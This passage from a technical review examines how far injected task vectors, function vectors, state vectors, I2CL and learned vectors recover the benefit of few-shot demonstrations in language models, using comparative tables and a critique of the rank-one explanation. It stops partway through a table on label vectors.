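Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent recovery in the main comparison is its lowest across the three templates. With the other two, one vector recovers nearly everything. The Qwen models have their highest recovery with the template used in the main comparison. Few-shot accuracy changes by only a few points between templates, so this variation comes from the vector method. Testing only the arrow template would have suggested that task vectors work on Llama and fail on Qwen.

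The method that Xiong and colleagues propose recovers what a single vector misses on translation, without demonstrations in the prompt. It adjusts attention heads in every layer, and it recovered 97 to 102 percent of the gain in all four models. On Qwen3-4B it did equally well when it adjusted only the template's fixed words and punctuation, not the query word. The missing part therefore seems to lie in other layers or other template tokens, and doesn't require anything specific to the query.

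### Does a larger model help?

Model size alone explains little of the variation in the 2023 task vector results. The recovered share was about 90 percent for LLaMA 7B and 13B and about 84 percent for LLaMA 30B. For the three Pythia models, which ranged from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, it was between about 84 and 88 percent. Larger models did better on some tasks where small ones did badly. For example, the share on English-to-Spanish translation rose from 24 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 55 percent in the largest.

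Function vectors did much better in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Llama 2 was also trained on about five times as much text as GPT-J, and function vectors did no better in GPT-NeoX, which has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J.

Comparing models within one family is fairer. Todd and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model receives a list of words and must transform only the last one. Llama 2 13B averaged 49 percent accuracy with each task's function vector and 78 percent with demonstrations, while Llama 2 70B averaged 62 and 80 percent. The vectors therefore recovered 63 percent of few-shot accuracy in the smaller model and 77 percent in the larger. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks, especially past tenses, where accuracy with the vector rose from 22 to 93 percent. On French, accuracy with the vector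 fell from 32 to 13 percent even though few-shot accuracy rose.

Among the newer models, the effect of size is also mixed. All six shares in the main comparison are higher for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B, but with the arrow template the translation share falls from 17 to 7 percent. Three of the six shares are lower for the larger Llama model than for the smaller one. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors made from instructions helped a one-billion-parameter Llama model less than they helped larger ones. Vectors may therefore help very small models less, but above a few billion parameters the method, task and template matter more than size.

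### Do more demonstrations help?

A researcher can use more demonstrations to build a task vector by putting more in each prompt or by averaging vectors from more prompts. On Uppercase with Llama-3.1-8B, neither made much difference. Xiong and colleagues found that the task vector improved only slightly with more demonstrations per prompt. Averaging over 32 prompts instead of 8 raised its accuracy from 87.50 to 88.28 percent, which is one more correct answer out of 128.

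*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes, as a possible explanation, that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration that combines all those in the original prompt. Adding demonstrations to the prompt would then change the combination, but the model would still receive the equivalent of one demonstration. This fits the result on factual-knowledge tasks, where accuracy with the vector was close to accuracy with one demonstration and below accuracy with three.

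The number of prompts matters more when tasks are hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues trained a small three-layer model on linear regression, where each task is a set of numerical weights to infer from examples. A vector from one prompt was useless, but performance rose steadily with 2, 5, 10 and 50 prompts, ending slightly below ordinary in-context learning. Regression weights can take any value, so two tasks can be almost identical, and a slightly wrong vector specifies a different task. For a model that has learned French and plurals from its training text, the vector can be much less precise because it only has to indicate which of these tasks to perform.

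## How much does one vector recover on text classification, and can a better vector close the gap?

On text classification, a single vector extracted from a few-shot run typically recovers between a third and a half of the gain from demonstrations, a much smaller share than on word-to-word tasks. More complex methods recover more, but they adjust many layers or compute a new vector for each query. A single vector trained on labeled examples can match few-shot accuracy, so one vector can be enough for at least some of these tasks, although the demonstrations may never produce such a vector.

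### Five models and eight datasets

Kwon and colleagues used eight datasets, in which the model had to classify news articles by topic (AGNews), encyclopedia entries by subject (DBPedia), questions by the type of answer needed (TREC), film reviews by sentiment (MR, SST-2 and the five-level SST-5), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj), and online posts as hateful or neutral (HateSpeech18). Each few-shot prompt had the same number of demonstrations for each label. Besides task vectors and function vectors, they tested state vectors, which combine information from several separator tokens, and implicit in-context learning (I2CL), which adds vectors at every layer.

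The last four columns give the recovered share, computed from average accuracies.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Function vector | Task vector | State vector | I2CL, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.48 | 82.66 | 17% | 38% | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.15 | 84.74 | 3% | 40% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.70 | 85.84 | 10% | 36% | 39% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.43 | 75.94 | 7% | 35% | 50% | 14% |
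| Llama 2 13B | 59.15 | 82.97 | 4% | 43% | 46% | 5% |

Function vectors do surprisingly badly on text classification, given their results on antonyms and capitals. On Llama-3.1-8B, three quarters of their total gain comes from TREC alone. The scoring may be part of the reason. Kwon and colleagues compare only the permitted labels, so a vector that makes all the label words more likely doesn't raise accuracy unless it also changes which label the model ranks highest for a particular text.

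### Which datasets resist

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. This table shows how many percentage points the demonstrations and the task vector add to zero-shot accuracy in two of the models.

| Dataset | Labels | Llama-3.1-8B: demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B: task vector | Share | Qwen2.5-7B: demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B: task vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
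| AGNews | 4 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 52% | 11.6 | 1.0 | 8% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 28.7 | 14.2 | 50% | 22.5 | 3.7 | 17% |
| HateSpeech18 | 2 | 13.7 | 7.0 | 51% | 23.4 | 5.5 | 24% |
| MR | 2 | 12.3 | 1.3 | 10% | 25.4 | 19.3 | 76% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 15% | 39.6 | 39.0 | 98% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 40% | 28.4 | 3.3 | 12% |
| Subj | 2 | 26.8 | 1.9 | 7% | 40.9 | 6.2 | 15% |
| TREC | 5 | 29.7 | 17.1 | 58% | 20.9 | 7.7 | 37% |

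Injected vectors most consistently perform poorly on Subj. On Llama 2 13B, demonstrations raise accuracy from 49.80 to 82.28 percent, but each of the four kinds of vector leaves it between 49.4 and 50.0 percent, no better than guessing. The task vector's best result on Subj is with Qwen3-8B, where it recovers 36 percent.

On the two-label film reviews in SST-2, the task vector recovers nearly all of the gain from demonstrations in Qwen2.5-7B but very little in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B already classifies 87 percent of these reviews correctly without demonstrations, so it has less to gain, but the vector still misses most of that gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector recovers 40 percent of the gain on average, but this figure depends heavily on MR and SST-2. On the other six datasets together, the vector recovers 19 percent.

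The number of labels doesn't explain the pattern. The vector recovers little of the gain on Subj in either model, even though Subj has only two labels. On DBPedia, which has 14, it recovers half the gain in Llama-3.1-8B.

### State vectors

A task vector comes from one separator after one dummy query, so it may contain information about that query that interferes with the real one. State vectors reduce this problem by averaging. Li, Liu and colleagues (*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, 2024) record the attention output at the separator in each of the first L layers of a few-shot run. In the zero-shot run, they replace the last separator's attention outputs in those layers with the recorded ones.

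Without averaging, this would be the same as using a task vector. The separator starts from the same embedding in both runs, and each multilayer perceptron acts only on the separator's own state. If all the separator's attention outputs in the first L layers match those in the few-shot run, its hidden state after layer L must match too. Li, Liu and colleagues note that the two methods may be functionally equivalent in this respect.

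The difference comes from a step called inner optimization, which averages the attention outputs at several separators in the same prompt. With the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, early →", it would average over the last two arrows, after "up" and "early". This dilutes what is specific to either word, but the arrow after "up" has only one demonstration before it. The averaged state vector still gives the last separator the same hidden state after layer L for every query, so for single-token answers, using it is equivalent to overwriting one hidden state with one fixed vector.

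A second step, momentum optimization, starts from an analogy with training. If we leave out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, the attention output at the separator is approximately

a ≈ (W₀ + Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

Here q is the vector the separator uses to look up information, and W₀ depends only on the query and the separator. Each demonstration token i adds a term v_i k_iᵀ. A step of gradient descent on a linear layer adds terms of the same form to its weights, so Li, Liu and colleagues treat the change from one separator to the next as a training step. They combine these changes with a standard momentum method and add the result to the averaged state vector. The analogy is approximate because real attention includes the softmax.

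Li, Liu and colleagues report that averaging alone improved average accuracy by 10.2 percent on Llama 2 7B and 5.9 percent on GPT-J across six datasets on antonyms, translation and facts. The benefit is smaller on classification. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, which also used averaging, state vectors scored 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points higher than task vectors on four models and 0.4 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Information about the dummy query therefore probably accounts for only a small part of what task vectors miss.

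### I2CL and the claim to match few-shot accuracy

I2CL recovers some of the lowest shares in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, but its developers claim that it matches few-shot prompting.

1. Run the model on each demonstration separately.
2. At the last token of each run, record two vectors per layer, the combined output of the attention heads and the output of the multilayer perceptron.
3. Average each of these vectors over the demonstrations, giving ā and m̄ for every layer.
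4. In the zero-shot run, mix them into every layer at every token.

The mixing rule for one layer is

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (λ_a ā + β_a a) + (λ_m m̄ + β_m m)

where a and m are the outputs that the layer computes for the query itself. The four coefficients λ_a, β_a, λ_m and β_m differ between layers. In Llama 2 7B, I2CL thus stores 64 vectors and 128 coefficients. Every λ starts at 0.1 and every β at 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the coefficients to make the correct labels of the demonstrations more likely, which takes one or two minutes and needs no further data. A coefficient can become negative, in which case the method subtracts the stored vector.

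In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same eight datasets and a ninth on emotions in dialogue. Llama 2 7B averaged 58.13 percent zero-shot, 76.37 percent few-shot and 75.12 percent with I2CL. I2CL therefore recovered 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot, while a task vector recovered 44 percent.

The near-tie is partly due to Subj, where demonstrations raised accuracy by only about one point, to 52.56 percent, while I2CL reached 73.84 percent. On the other eight datasets, I2CL recovered 80 percent of the gain from demonstrations. The effect is stronger in GPT-J. Its few-shot and I2CL averages are almost identical, at 68.14 and 68.07 percent, but demonstrations lowered its accuracy on three of the nine datasets. On the other six, I2CL recovered 74 percent of the gain. Both shares are much higher than a task vector's, but I2CL still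 falls short of few-shot accuracy on these datasets.

I2CL also depends on injecting at many points. When Li, Xu and colleagues restricted it to the last token, average accuracy on Llama 2 7B fell to 66.75 percent, a recovered share of 47 percent, close to the task vector's. When they used all tokens but only a third of the layers, I2CL recovered 33 percent with the middle third, 32 percent with the last third and nothing with the first.

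The tuning matters even more. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels at one stage or the other:

| Labels when building the vectors | Labels when tuning the coefficients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 75.12 |
| random | correct | 74.37 |
| correct | random | 46.85 |

Random labels barely affect the stored vectors, but using them during tuning lowers accuracy below the zero-shot level. Most of the information about which label belongs to which text therefore comes from the 128 coefficients. The vectors are also necessary, since replacing them with random noise cut accuracy to 34.61 percent. I2CL is best understood as a very small form of training that uses vectors from the model.

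This explains its poor results in the main comparison by Kwon and colleagues. They wanted to compare methods without gradient-based training, so they left the coefficients at their starting values. In an appendix, they tuned the coefficients according to the original procedure, and the recovered shares changed a great deal:

| Model | I2CL, untuned | I2CL, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 108% |
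| Llama 2 13B | 5% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 27% |

The share for Qwen3-8B is based on 74.02 percent, the mean of the eight scores that Kwon and colleagues list, because their printed average (72.10) doesn't match those scores. The 108 percent share for Llama 2 7B is again due largely to the Subj dataset; without it, the share is 86 percent.

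So the original claim roughly holds for the Llama 2 models and fails for the three newer ones. Li, Xu and colleagues also reported a tie on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, where few-shot prompting and I2CL both average 72.2 percent over nine datasets. (Their table lists both averages as about 81 percent, apparently because they divided by eight instead of nine.) Much of the disagreement comes from the few-shot baseline. On the eight datasets that both groups used, Li, Xu and colleagues measured 74.6 percent for I2CL and 74.7 percent for few-shot prompting on Llama 3 8B. Kwon and colleagues measured 71.8 percent for I2CL and 82.7 percent for few-shot prompting on Llama-3.1-8B. Li, Xu and colleagues used five demonstrations per label, except on DBPedia, where they used one. Kwon and colleagues used 15 per label on the two-label datasets and two on DBPedia. The models also differ, but I2CL can more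 easily match a few-shot prompt that is weaker.

### A separate correction for each query

Kwon and colleagues propose a method that recovers more without any labels beyond those in the demonstrations. Their linear task vector acts on the last token after the final layer, just before the model converts the hidden state into probabilities. They take 256 unlabeled queries and run each one twice, with and without the demonstrations. For query j, h_j is the final hidden state without demonstrations, and y_j is how far the demonstrations shift it. They then look for a matrix W that predicts the shift from the zero-shot state:

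minimize Σ_j ‖y_j − W h_j‖² + λ‖W‖²

This is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear map. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalizes large entries in W, which has nearly 17 million entries in Llama-3.1-8B, far too many for 256 queries to determine. The minimum has an exact formula, so no gradient descent is necessary. For a new query with zero-shot state h(x), the method adds

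v(x) = W h(x)

Because v(x) changes with each query, a linear task vector is not one fixed vector. The exact solution also implies that v(x) is always a weighted sum of the 256 observed shifts:

v(x) = Σ_j c_j(x) y_j

The weights c_j(x) depend on how the new query's state relates to the 256 stored states. In this respect, the method is closer to nearest neighbors than to the one-vector hypothesis.

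The linear task vector recovers more than any vector read from the few-shot run in all five models:

| Model | Best of task, state and function vectors | Linear task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 69% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46% | 85% |

This method does especially well on Subj in Llama 2 13B, where it reaches 78.76 percent accuracy and recovers 89 percent, while the other methods recovered nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it recovers only 30 percent on Subj, and the result varies widely between sets of demonstrations.

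On Llama-3.1-8B, fitting W on more queries raises the recovered share from about 45 percent with 64 queries to 58 percent with 128 and 61 percent with 256. State vectors, the best of the older methods, still recover only 47 percent when given 256 labeled queries. A more flexible map also recovers more than W. A small neural network with two layers recovers 74 percent and one with 16 layers recovers 83 percent, but both require training.

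The fixed last-layer vector that scored below zero-shot accuracy was the average of these shifts. Kwon and colleagues conclude from its failure that the correction has to depend on the query. At the final layer, this follows from simple algebra. Suppose the matrix U converts the final state into scores for the labels. Adding a fixed vector c gives

U(h + c) = Uh + Uc

The term Uc is the same for every query, so with two labels it can only move the threshold between them. A fixed vector added at this point can correct a general bias towards one label, but it can't change how the model ranks the texts, such as which of two reviews it rates as more positive.

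This argument does not apply to a fixed vector at a middle layer, because the remaining layers can combine it differently with each query. The failure of the average shift is therefore not evidence that one vector is insufficient at a middle layer.

Kwon and colleagues also fitted linear task vectors for a small model using the outputs of a larger one. With vectors fitted to the outputs of Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 80.00 percent, compared with 58.78 percent zero-shot and 80.61 percent with its own demonstrations. That is 97 percent of the gain from demonstrations, but part of it comes from the larger model being better at the tasks. On Subj, the small model reached 90.24 percent with the larger model's vector and 76.00 percent with demonstrations. On TREC, where the larger model is worse at using demonstrations than the smaller one, accuracy fell from 84.32 percent with the small model's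 own vector to 71.16 percent with the larger model's.

### Is the shortfall in extraction or in capacity?

An extracted vector may recover so little because no single vector at one layer could make the model perform the task well. Alternatively, a suitable vector might exist, but copying a hidden state or adding up head outputs doesn't produce it.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, tested this by training a vector directly. They add a vector θ to the last token's hidden state at one layer and use gradient descent to find the θ that minimizes

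−log p(y | x, θ)

where y is the correct answer to query x. The model's weights do not change, so training adjusts only the numbers in θ, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.

They used seven datasets. Three are word tasks (capitals, capitalization and antonyms), and four are classification tasks. Two of these, SST-2 and TREC, also appear in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues. In the other two, SNLI and RTE, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On Llama-3.1-8B, with every vector injected at layer 16 of 32, average accuracy was 37.8 percent with a task vector, 37.3 percent with a function vector and 83.5 percent with a learned task vector. Few-shot prompting with eight demonstrations scored just under 80 percent. The other models that they tested with all three vectors show a similar gap:

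| Model | Task vector | Function vector | Learned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3 | 51.8 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.7 | 41.6 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7 | 33.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.6 | 19.5 | 78.7 |

Yang, Cho and colleagues also give zero-shot accuracy for three larger models, so we can compute the learned vector's recovered share. It is 95 percent for Llama 3 70B, 86 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and 100 percent for Yi-34B. They also report that the vector outperforms few-shot prompting on a free-text task.

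These results are strong evidence against a general limit on the capacity of a single vector. On these tasks, one vector at one layer can bring accuracy close to or above the few-shot level. Extracted vectors in the same position did much worse, so their shortfall must come from how researchers obtain them.

The size of the gap is less certain. Layer 16 is the middle of the model and may not be the best layer for an extracted vector. Hendel and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues instead searched for the best layer on each task. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that the learned vector was better than the extracted one at every layer, by a margin that varied with depth.

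The scoring differs too. In the tests by Yang, Cho and colleagues, the model could apparently answer with any word, so a vector gains a lot of accuracy just by making the label words likely. The vector learned on SNLI scored 46 percent on RTE, which shares the labels "true" and "false", and at most 1.3 percent on the other five datasets. The RTE score is no better than guessing between the two labels. The vector evidently transferred the answer words, but there is no sign that it transferred the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

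### What training on labels adds

A learned task vector can also contain information missing from the demonstrations. On the antonym task, Yang, Cho and colleagues trained the vector on 240 labeled pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop, while the few-shot prompt contained eight. The vector could therefore learn details of a dataset that eight examples don't reveal, such as how annotators distinguish two kinds of question. Recovering what the demonstrations contributed would at most match few-shot accuracy, so it can't explain the vector's lead over few-shot prompting.

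Yang, Cho and colleagues also trained vectors for prompts that already contained eight demonstrations. These vectors raised accuracy from just under 80 to 84.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 81.9 to 88.4 percent on Llama 3 70B and from 81.3 to 89.7 percent on Yi-34B, which suggests that training does more than reproduce the effect of the demonstrations. Adding extracted vectors to few-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy, to 56.1 percent with a task vector and 74.8 percent with a function vector.

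The learned vector therefore provides evidence about what one vector can elicit from a model, but little about what a few-shot prompt puts into the separator's hidden state. In a normal few-shot run, that state could lack part of the task because later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. Gradient descent can change only θ, so any task information it learns must go there.

I2CL is a fairer comparison in one respect because it trains only on labels that are also in the few-shot prompt. The high shares it recovers on Llama 2 suggest that a handful of labels can be enough for training with gradient descent. But I2CL injects vectors at every layer and token, so its results don't show what one vector could do with the same data.

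The capacity result also covers few of the difficult cases. Yang, Cho and colleagues did not include Subj, where extracted vectors fail most consistently, or DBPedia, which has 14 labels.

A more direct test would combine the two approaches by training one fixed vector at a middle layer to reproduce the model's few-shot output probabilities on unlabeled queries, using the same demonstrations throughout. Because the vector would be trained on the model's outputs instead of the correct answers, it would have to reproduce the model's few-shot mistakes too. If it matched the few-shot probabilities on new queries, one vector could replace those demonstrations. If it didn't, but a vector trained on correct labels performed the task well, the demonstrations must affect the model in ways that one fixed vector can't reproduce.

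## Which short-answer tasks defeat a single vector?

Extracted vectors do badly on some tasks where few-shot prompting works, even though the answer is a single word, letter or digit. Some of these tasks are two-way mappings, where the model has to apply a rule to some queries and its reverse to others. Others are categorization tasks, where the model has to infer the boundary between two categories from several labeled examples.

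### Two-way mappings

Switching the case of letters is a two-way mapping. Given "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model should answer "d". In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yuxin Dong and colleagues built such tasks by combining an ordinary task with its reverse. They tested LLaMA 7B on each direction separately and on both together, using ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

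| Task | Forward: few-shot | Forward: vector | Reverse: few-shot | Reverse: vector | Two-way: few-shot | Two-way: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and capitals | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English and Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| "go" and "going" | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
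| "go" and "went" | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| "go" and "gone" | 82 | 82 | 94 | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |

On the letter-case task, the model answers every query correctly with demonstrations but only 55 percent with the vector. With the vector, it can still find the right letter but doesn't reliably choose the right case.

Dong and colleagues describe the two-way results with the vector as close to random, which they put at 50 percent, but half the one-way accuracy is a better comparison. The model can output any word, so chance accuracy on a task such as translation is not 50 percent. A model that knew both rules but chose between them at random, or always applied the same one, would score roughly half its one-way accuracy. With the vector, one-way accuracy averages 84.5 percent over the eight tasks. Half of that is 42 percent, which is also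 the average two-way accuracy. The vector therefore seems to convey which pair of rules is involved, but not which of them the query needs.

The model also has trouble choosing the direction with few-shot prompting. Average few-shot accuracy falls from 92 percent on the one-way tasks to 69 percent on the two-way tasks, so by the same reasoning the model picks the right direction about three quarters of the time. Letter case is the only one of the eight where few-shot accuracy doesn't fall. For "go" and "went", few-shot accuracy is only 52 percent, which means much of the difficulty there doesn't come from the vector. Accuracy still falls more with the vector than with demonstrations, so the accuracy ratio drops from 92 percent on the one-way tasks to 61 percent on the two-way tasks.

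On two other tasks that work in both directions, the vector recovers most of the accuracy the model gets from demonstrations. When the model has to copy a letter, it scores 100 percent with demonstrations and 98 percent with the vector. On antonyms, where "happy" should give "sad" and "sad" should give "happy", it scores 83 percent with demonstrations and 73 percent with the vector.

### The one-demonstration conjecture

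Dong and colleagues derived the failure on two-way tasks from their conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration. In the 2025 version of their paper, this demonstration is a linear combination of the original ones. In the looser version published at ICLR 2026, the vector encodes one "representative" demonstration distilled from the originals. Both versions predict that vectors fail on what the paper calls high-rank mappings.

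The theory behind the prediction concerns a simplified model with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its tasks are linear regressions, in which inputs and outputs are vectors and a matrix W, different for each task, gives y = Wx. Each demonstration takes up three positions, for the input x_i, the arrow and the output y_i. Dong and colleagues looked for settings of the model's weights at which the gradient of the training loss vanishes, since training can come to rest there. In the settings they found, attention joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the arrow:

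x̄ = Σ_i β_i x_i

ȳ = Σ_i β_i y_i

The pair (x̄, ȳ) has the same form as an ordinary demonstration, so copying it into a run that contains only a query gives the remaining layers one demonstration.

To see how much one demonstration can do, take the simplest linear-attention model, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. For a query x, it predicts

ŷ = η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

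where η is a constant. The model adds up the demonstrated outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. This is the same as multiplying x by the matrix η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ, which serves as an estimate of W. With only the combined demonstration, the estimate becomes

W′ = η ȳ x̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so it maps every input to a multiple of the same vector, ȳ. Several demonstrations can produce a matrix of higher rank because each one adds its own term.

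A rank-one matrix can't swap two vectors except in special cases. Suppose that x and y are nonzero, and that W = uvᵀ turns x into y and y back into x. Then

y = Wx = (v · x) u

x = Wy = (v · y) u

Both x and y are multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Substituting this into the second equation gives

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x

So c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. Both cases are possible, since the matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to itself and its negative maps x to −x.

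Dong and colleagues match these cases to the two tasks on which the vector did well, copying (y = x) and antonyms (which they treat as y = −x). They take the vector's poor results on the other two-way tasks as confirmation that it can express only rank-one mappings.

### Does the rank-one argument apply to real models?

Taken literally, the argument rules out too much. A rank-one matrix can't capitalize letters even in one direction, because it would turn "a" and "b" into multiples of the same vector and so couldn't produce both "A" and "B". The same goes for naming a country's capital or forming plurals. Yet LLaMA 7B capitalizes 91 percent of letters with a task vector. The model learned which small and capital letters correspond during training, so the vector only has to indicate that this knowledge applies. The model might also have learned to switch case, and the proof doesn't rule out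 a vector that indicates that operation instead.

A simpler explanation of the failures also relies on single demonstrations but doesn't need the matrix. One demonstration of a two-way task shows only one direction, so "a → A" fits both capitalizing and switching case. Blending it with "B → b" might produce a vector that suggests both capitalizing and lowercasing without recording which inputs each rule applies to. Copying and antonyms would be exceptions because a single rule covers every query. For example, the model can look for a word's opposite without first classifying the word.

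Unlike the rank-one argument, this explanation doesn't require the model to represent "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors. A test could separate the two explanations with another relation that is its own reverse, such as naming a person's spouse. There is no reason to expect the vectors for two spouses to be negatives of each other, so a single vector should fail on this task if the rank-one argument is right and work if the simpler explanation is right.

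The idea that vectors combine demonstrations has better support. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly each attention link in LLaMA 7B affected the model's loss by multiplying its attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The patterns resembled those in the linear model. Information first moved from each input to its output, then from the demonstrations to the arrows. The second step came just before the layer where injecting a task vector worked best.

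Wang and colleagues tested the combination more directly, using function vectors from single prompts. They blocked attention so that the last token could take in only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the function vector that resulted. After doing this for every demonstration in a prompt, they fitted the full prompt's function vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i

The weight w_i depended only on a demonstration's position and was the same for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the actual function vector, where 1 means identical directions, and accounted for at least 87.5 percent of the variance. Injecting the sum into runs without demonstrations also recovered most of the accuracy that the actual function vector gave.

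These results are about how the vector forms. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can still process it in ways no linear model captures, and their tasks did not include two-way mappings.

Real models also differ from the linear model in how they weight demonstrations. The linear model gives more weight to demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query, while the attention heads behind function vectors give more weight to those that make the task clear. For example, "let → let" could illustrate either copying or the past tense, but "make → made" rules out copying. In prompts where only three of ten demonstrations were clear, Wang and colleagues found that those three received 61 percent of the heads' attention to demonstrations. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, that share fell to 32 percent, close to the 30 percent that an equal division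 would give.

### How many demonstrations is a vector worth?

If a vector is equivalent to one demonstration, it should score about as well as a one-shot prompt. Dong and colleagues compared the two on LLaMA 13B, building each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations.

| Type of task | Vector alone | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
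| Letters and lists | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Word forms and antonyms | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
| Two-way tasks | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

Factual tasks are the only ones on which the vector merely matches a single demonstration. On word forms and antonyms, it beats one demonstration by 29 points and also outperforms three. In Pythia 12B, it beats one demonstration on these tasks by 26 points.

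The 2026 wording fits these results better than the original. A single demonstration chosen at random can be a poor or ambiguous example, and one distilled from ten could be much clearer. The looser wording is also harder to refute because it no longer predicts a particular score.

Dong and colleagues found that injected vectors closely matched one-shot prompting in small linear-attention models trained on regression, but they tested the vectors only on regressions where W had rank one. In such a task, every output lies on one line, which a single demonstration reveals. The experiment therefore supports the equivalence where one demonstration is nearly enough, but doesn't test the predicted failure on mappings of higher rank.

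### Injecting several vectors

The conjecture suggests that injecting several vectors could help by giving the model several combined demonstrations. A prompt with N demonstrations has N + 1 arrows, including the one after the query. Dong and colleagues built N + 1 task vectors from separate prompts with ten demonstrations each and overwrote every arrow's hidden state with one of them. They compared this with overwriting only the last arrow's hidden state. Both methods kept the N demonstrations in the prompt, so they supplement few-shot prompting rather than replace it.

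The results for LLaMA 13B on two-way tasks were:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the vector at the last arrow. Vectors at the other arrows add between 1.3 and 2.1 points, which is similar to the variation between repeated trials, although the gain appears in all four rows. Across all types of task, the average gain is between half a point and one point. Both vector methods' scores come from whichever layer gave the highest accuracy, which favors them over plain prompting.

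In the linear model, each arrow counts equally as a demonstration, so extra vectors should help more than they do. Dong and colleagues suggest that real models rely mostly on the last arrow because it is the only one that can attend to the whole prompt. The small gain is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture. The two-way tasks also remain unsolved, since five vectors and four demonstrations together reach only 72.5 percent.

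### Categorization tasks

A single demonstration is even less informative when the model has to learn a boundary. In one task from *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the model is given strings of letters labeled 1 if they have more than five letters and 0 otherwise, such as "aab → 0, abaabb → 1". One labeled string fits countless rules, and even a correct guess that length matters doesn't determine the cutoff. LLaMA 7B needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80 percent accuracy on this task. On naming capitals, one demonstration raised its accuracy from 0 to 70 percent, and more demonstrations helped only a little.

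The final version of *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the hidden state at each demonstration's label token encodes part of the rule, and calls this state a local task vector. Zheng, Ma and colleagues argue that on "knowledge" tasks, such as naming capitals, these local vectors later merge into one task vector at the last separator, but on categorization tasks they don't merge, and the model has to draw on all of them to answer.

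To test this, they transferred the hidden states at the labels from one few-shot run to another:

1. Run the model on a prompt with correctly labeled demonstrations.
2. Copy the hidden state of every label token after one layer.
3. Start a run on a second prompt with the same number of demonstrations, but with different inputs and random labels.
4. At the same layer, overwrite each label token's hidden state with the copied one from the same place in the first prompt.
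5. Let the model finish and take its answer to the query.

The second prompt gives no usable evidence of the rule, so any accuracy above chance must come from the copied states. The researchers also tested ordinary task vectors for comparison.

The categorization tests used strings made only of "a" and "b", strings of mixed letters, single digits (labeled 1 if the digit is at least 5) and pairs of numbers (labeled 1 if the second is at least as large as the first). The knowledge tests covered antonyms, capitals, languages, professions and religions. The next table gives averages over these tests. The task vector is averaged over many runs, which usually improves its performance on knowledge tasks, while the label vectors come from a single run.

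| Model | Categorization: few-shot | Task vector | Label vectors | Knowledge: few-shot | Task vector | Label vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
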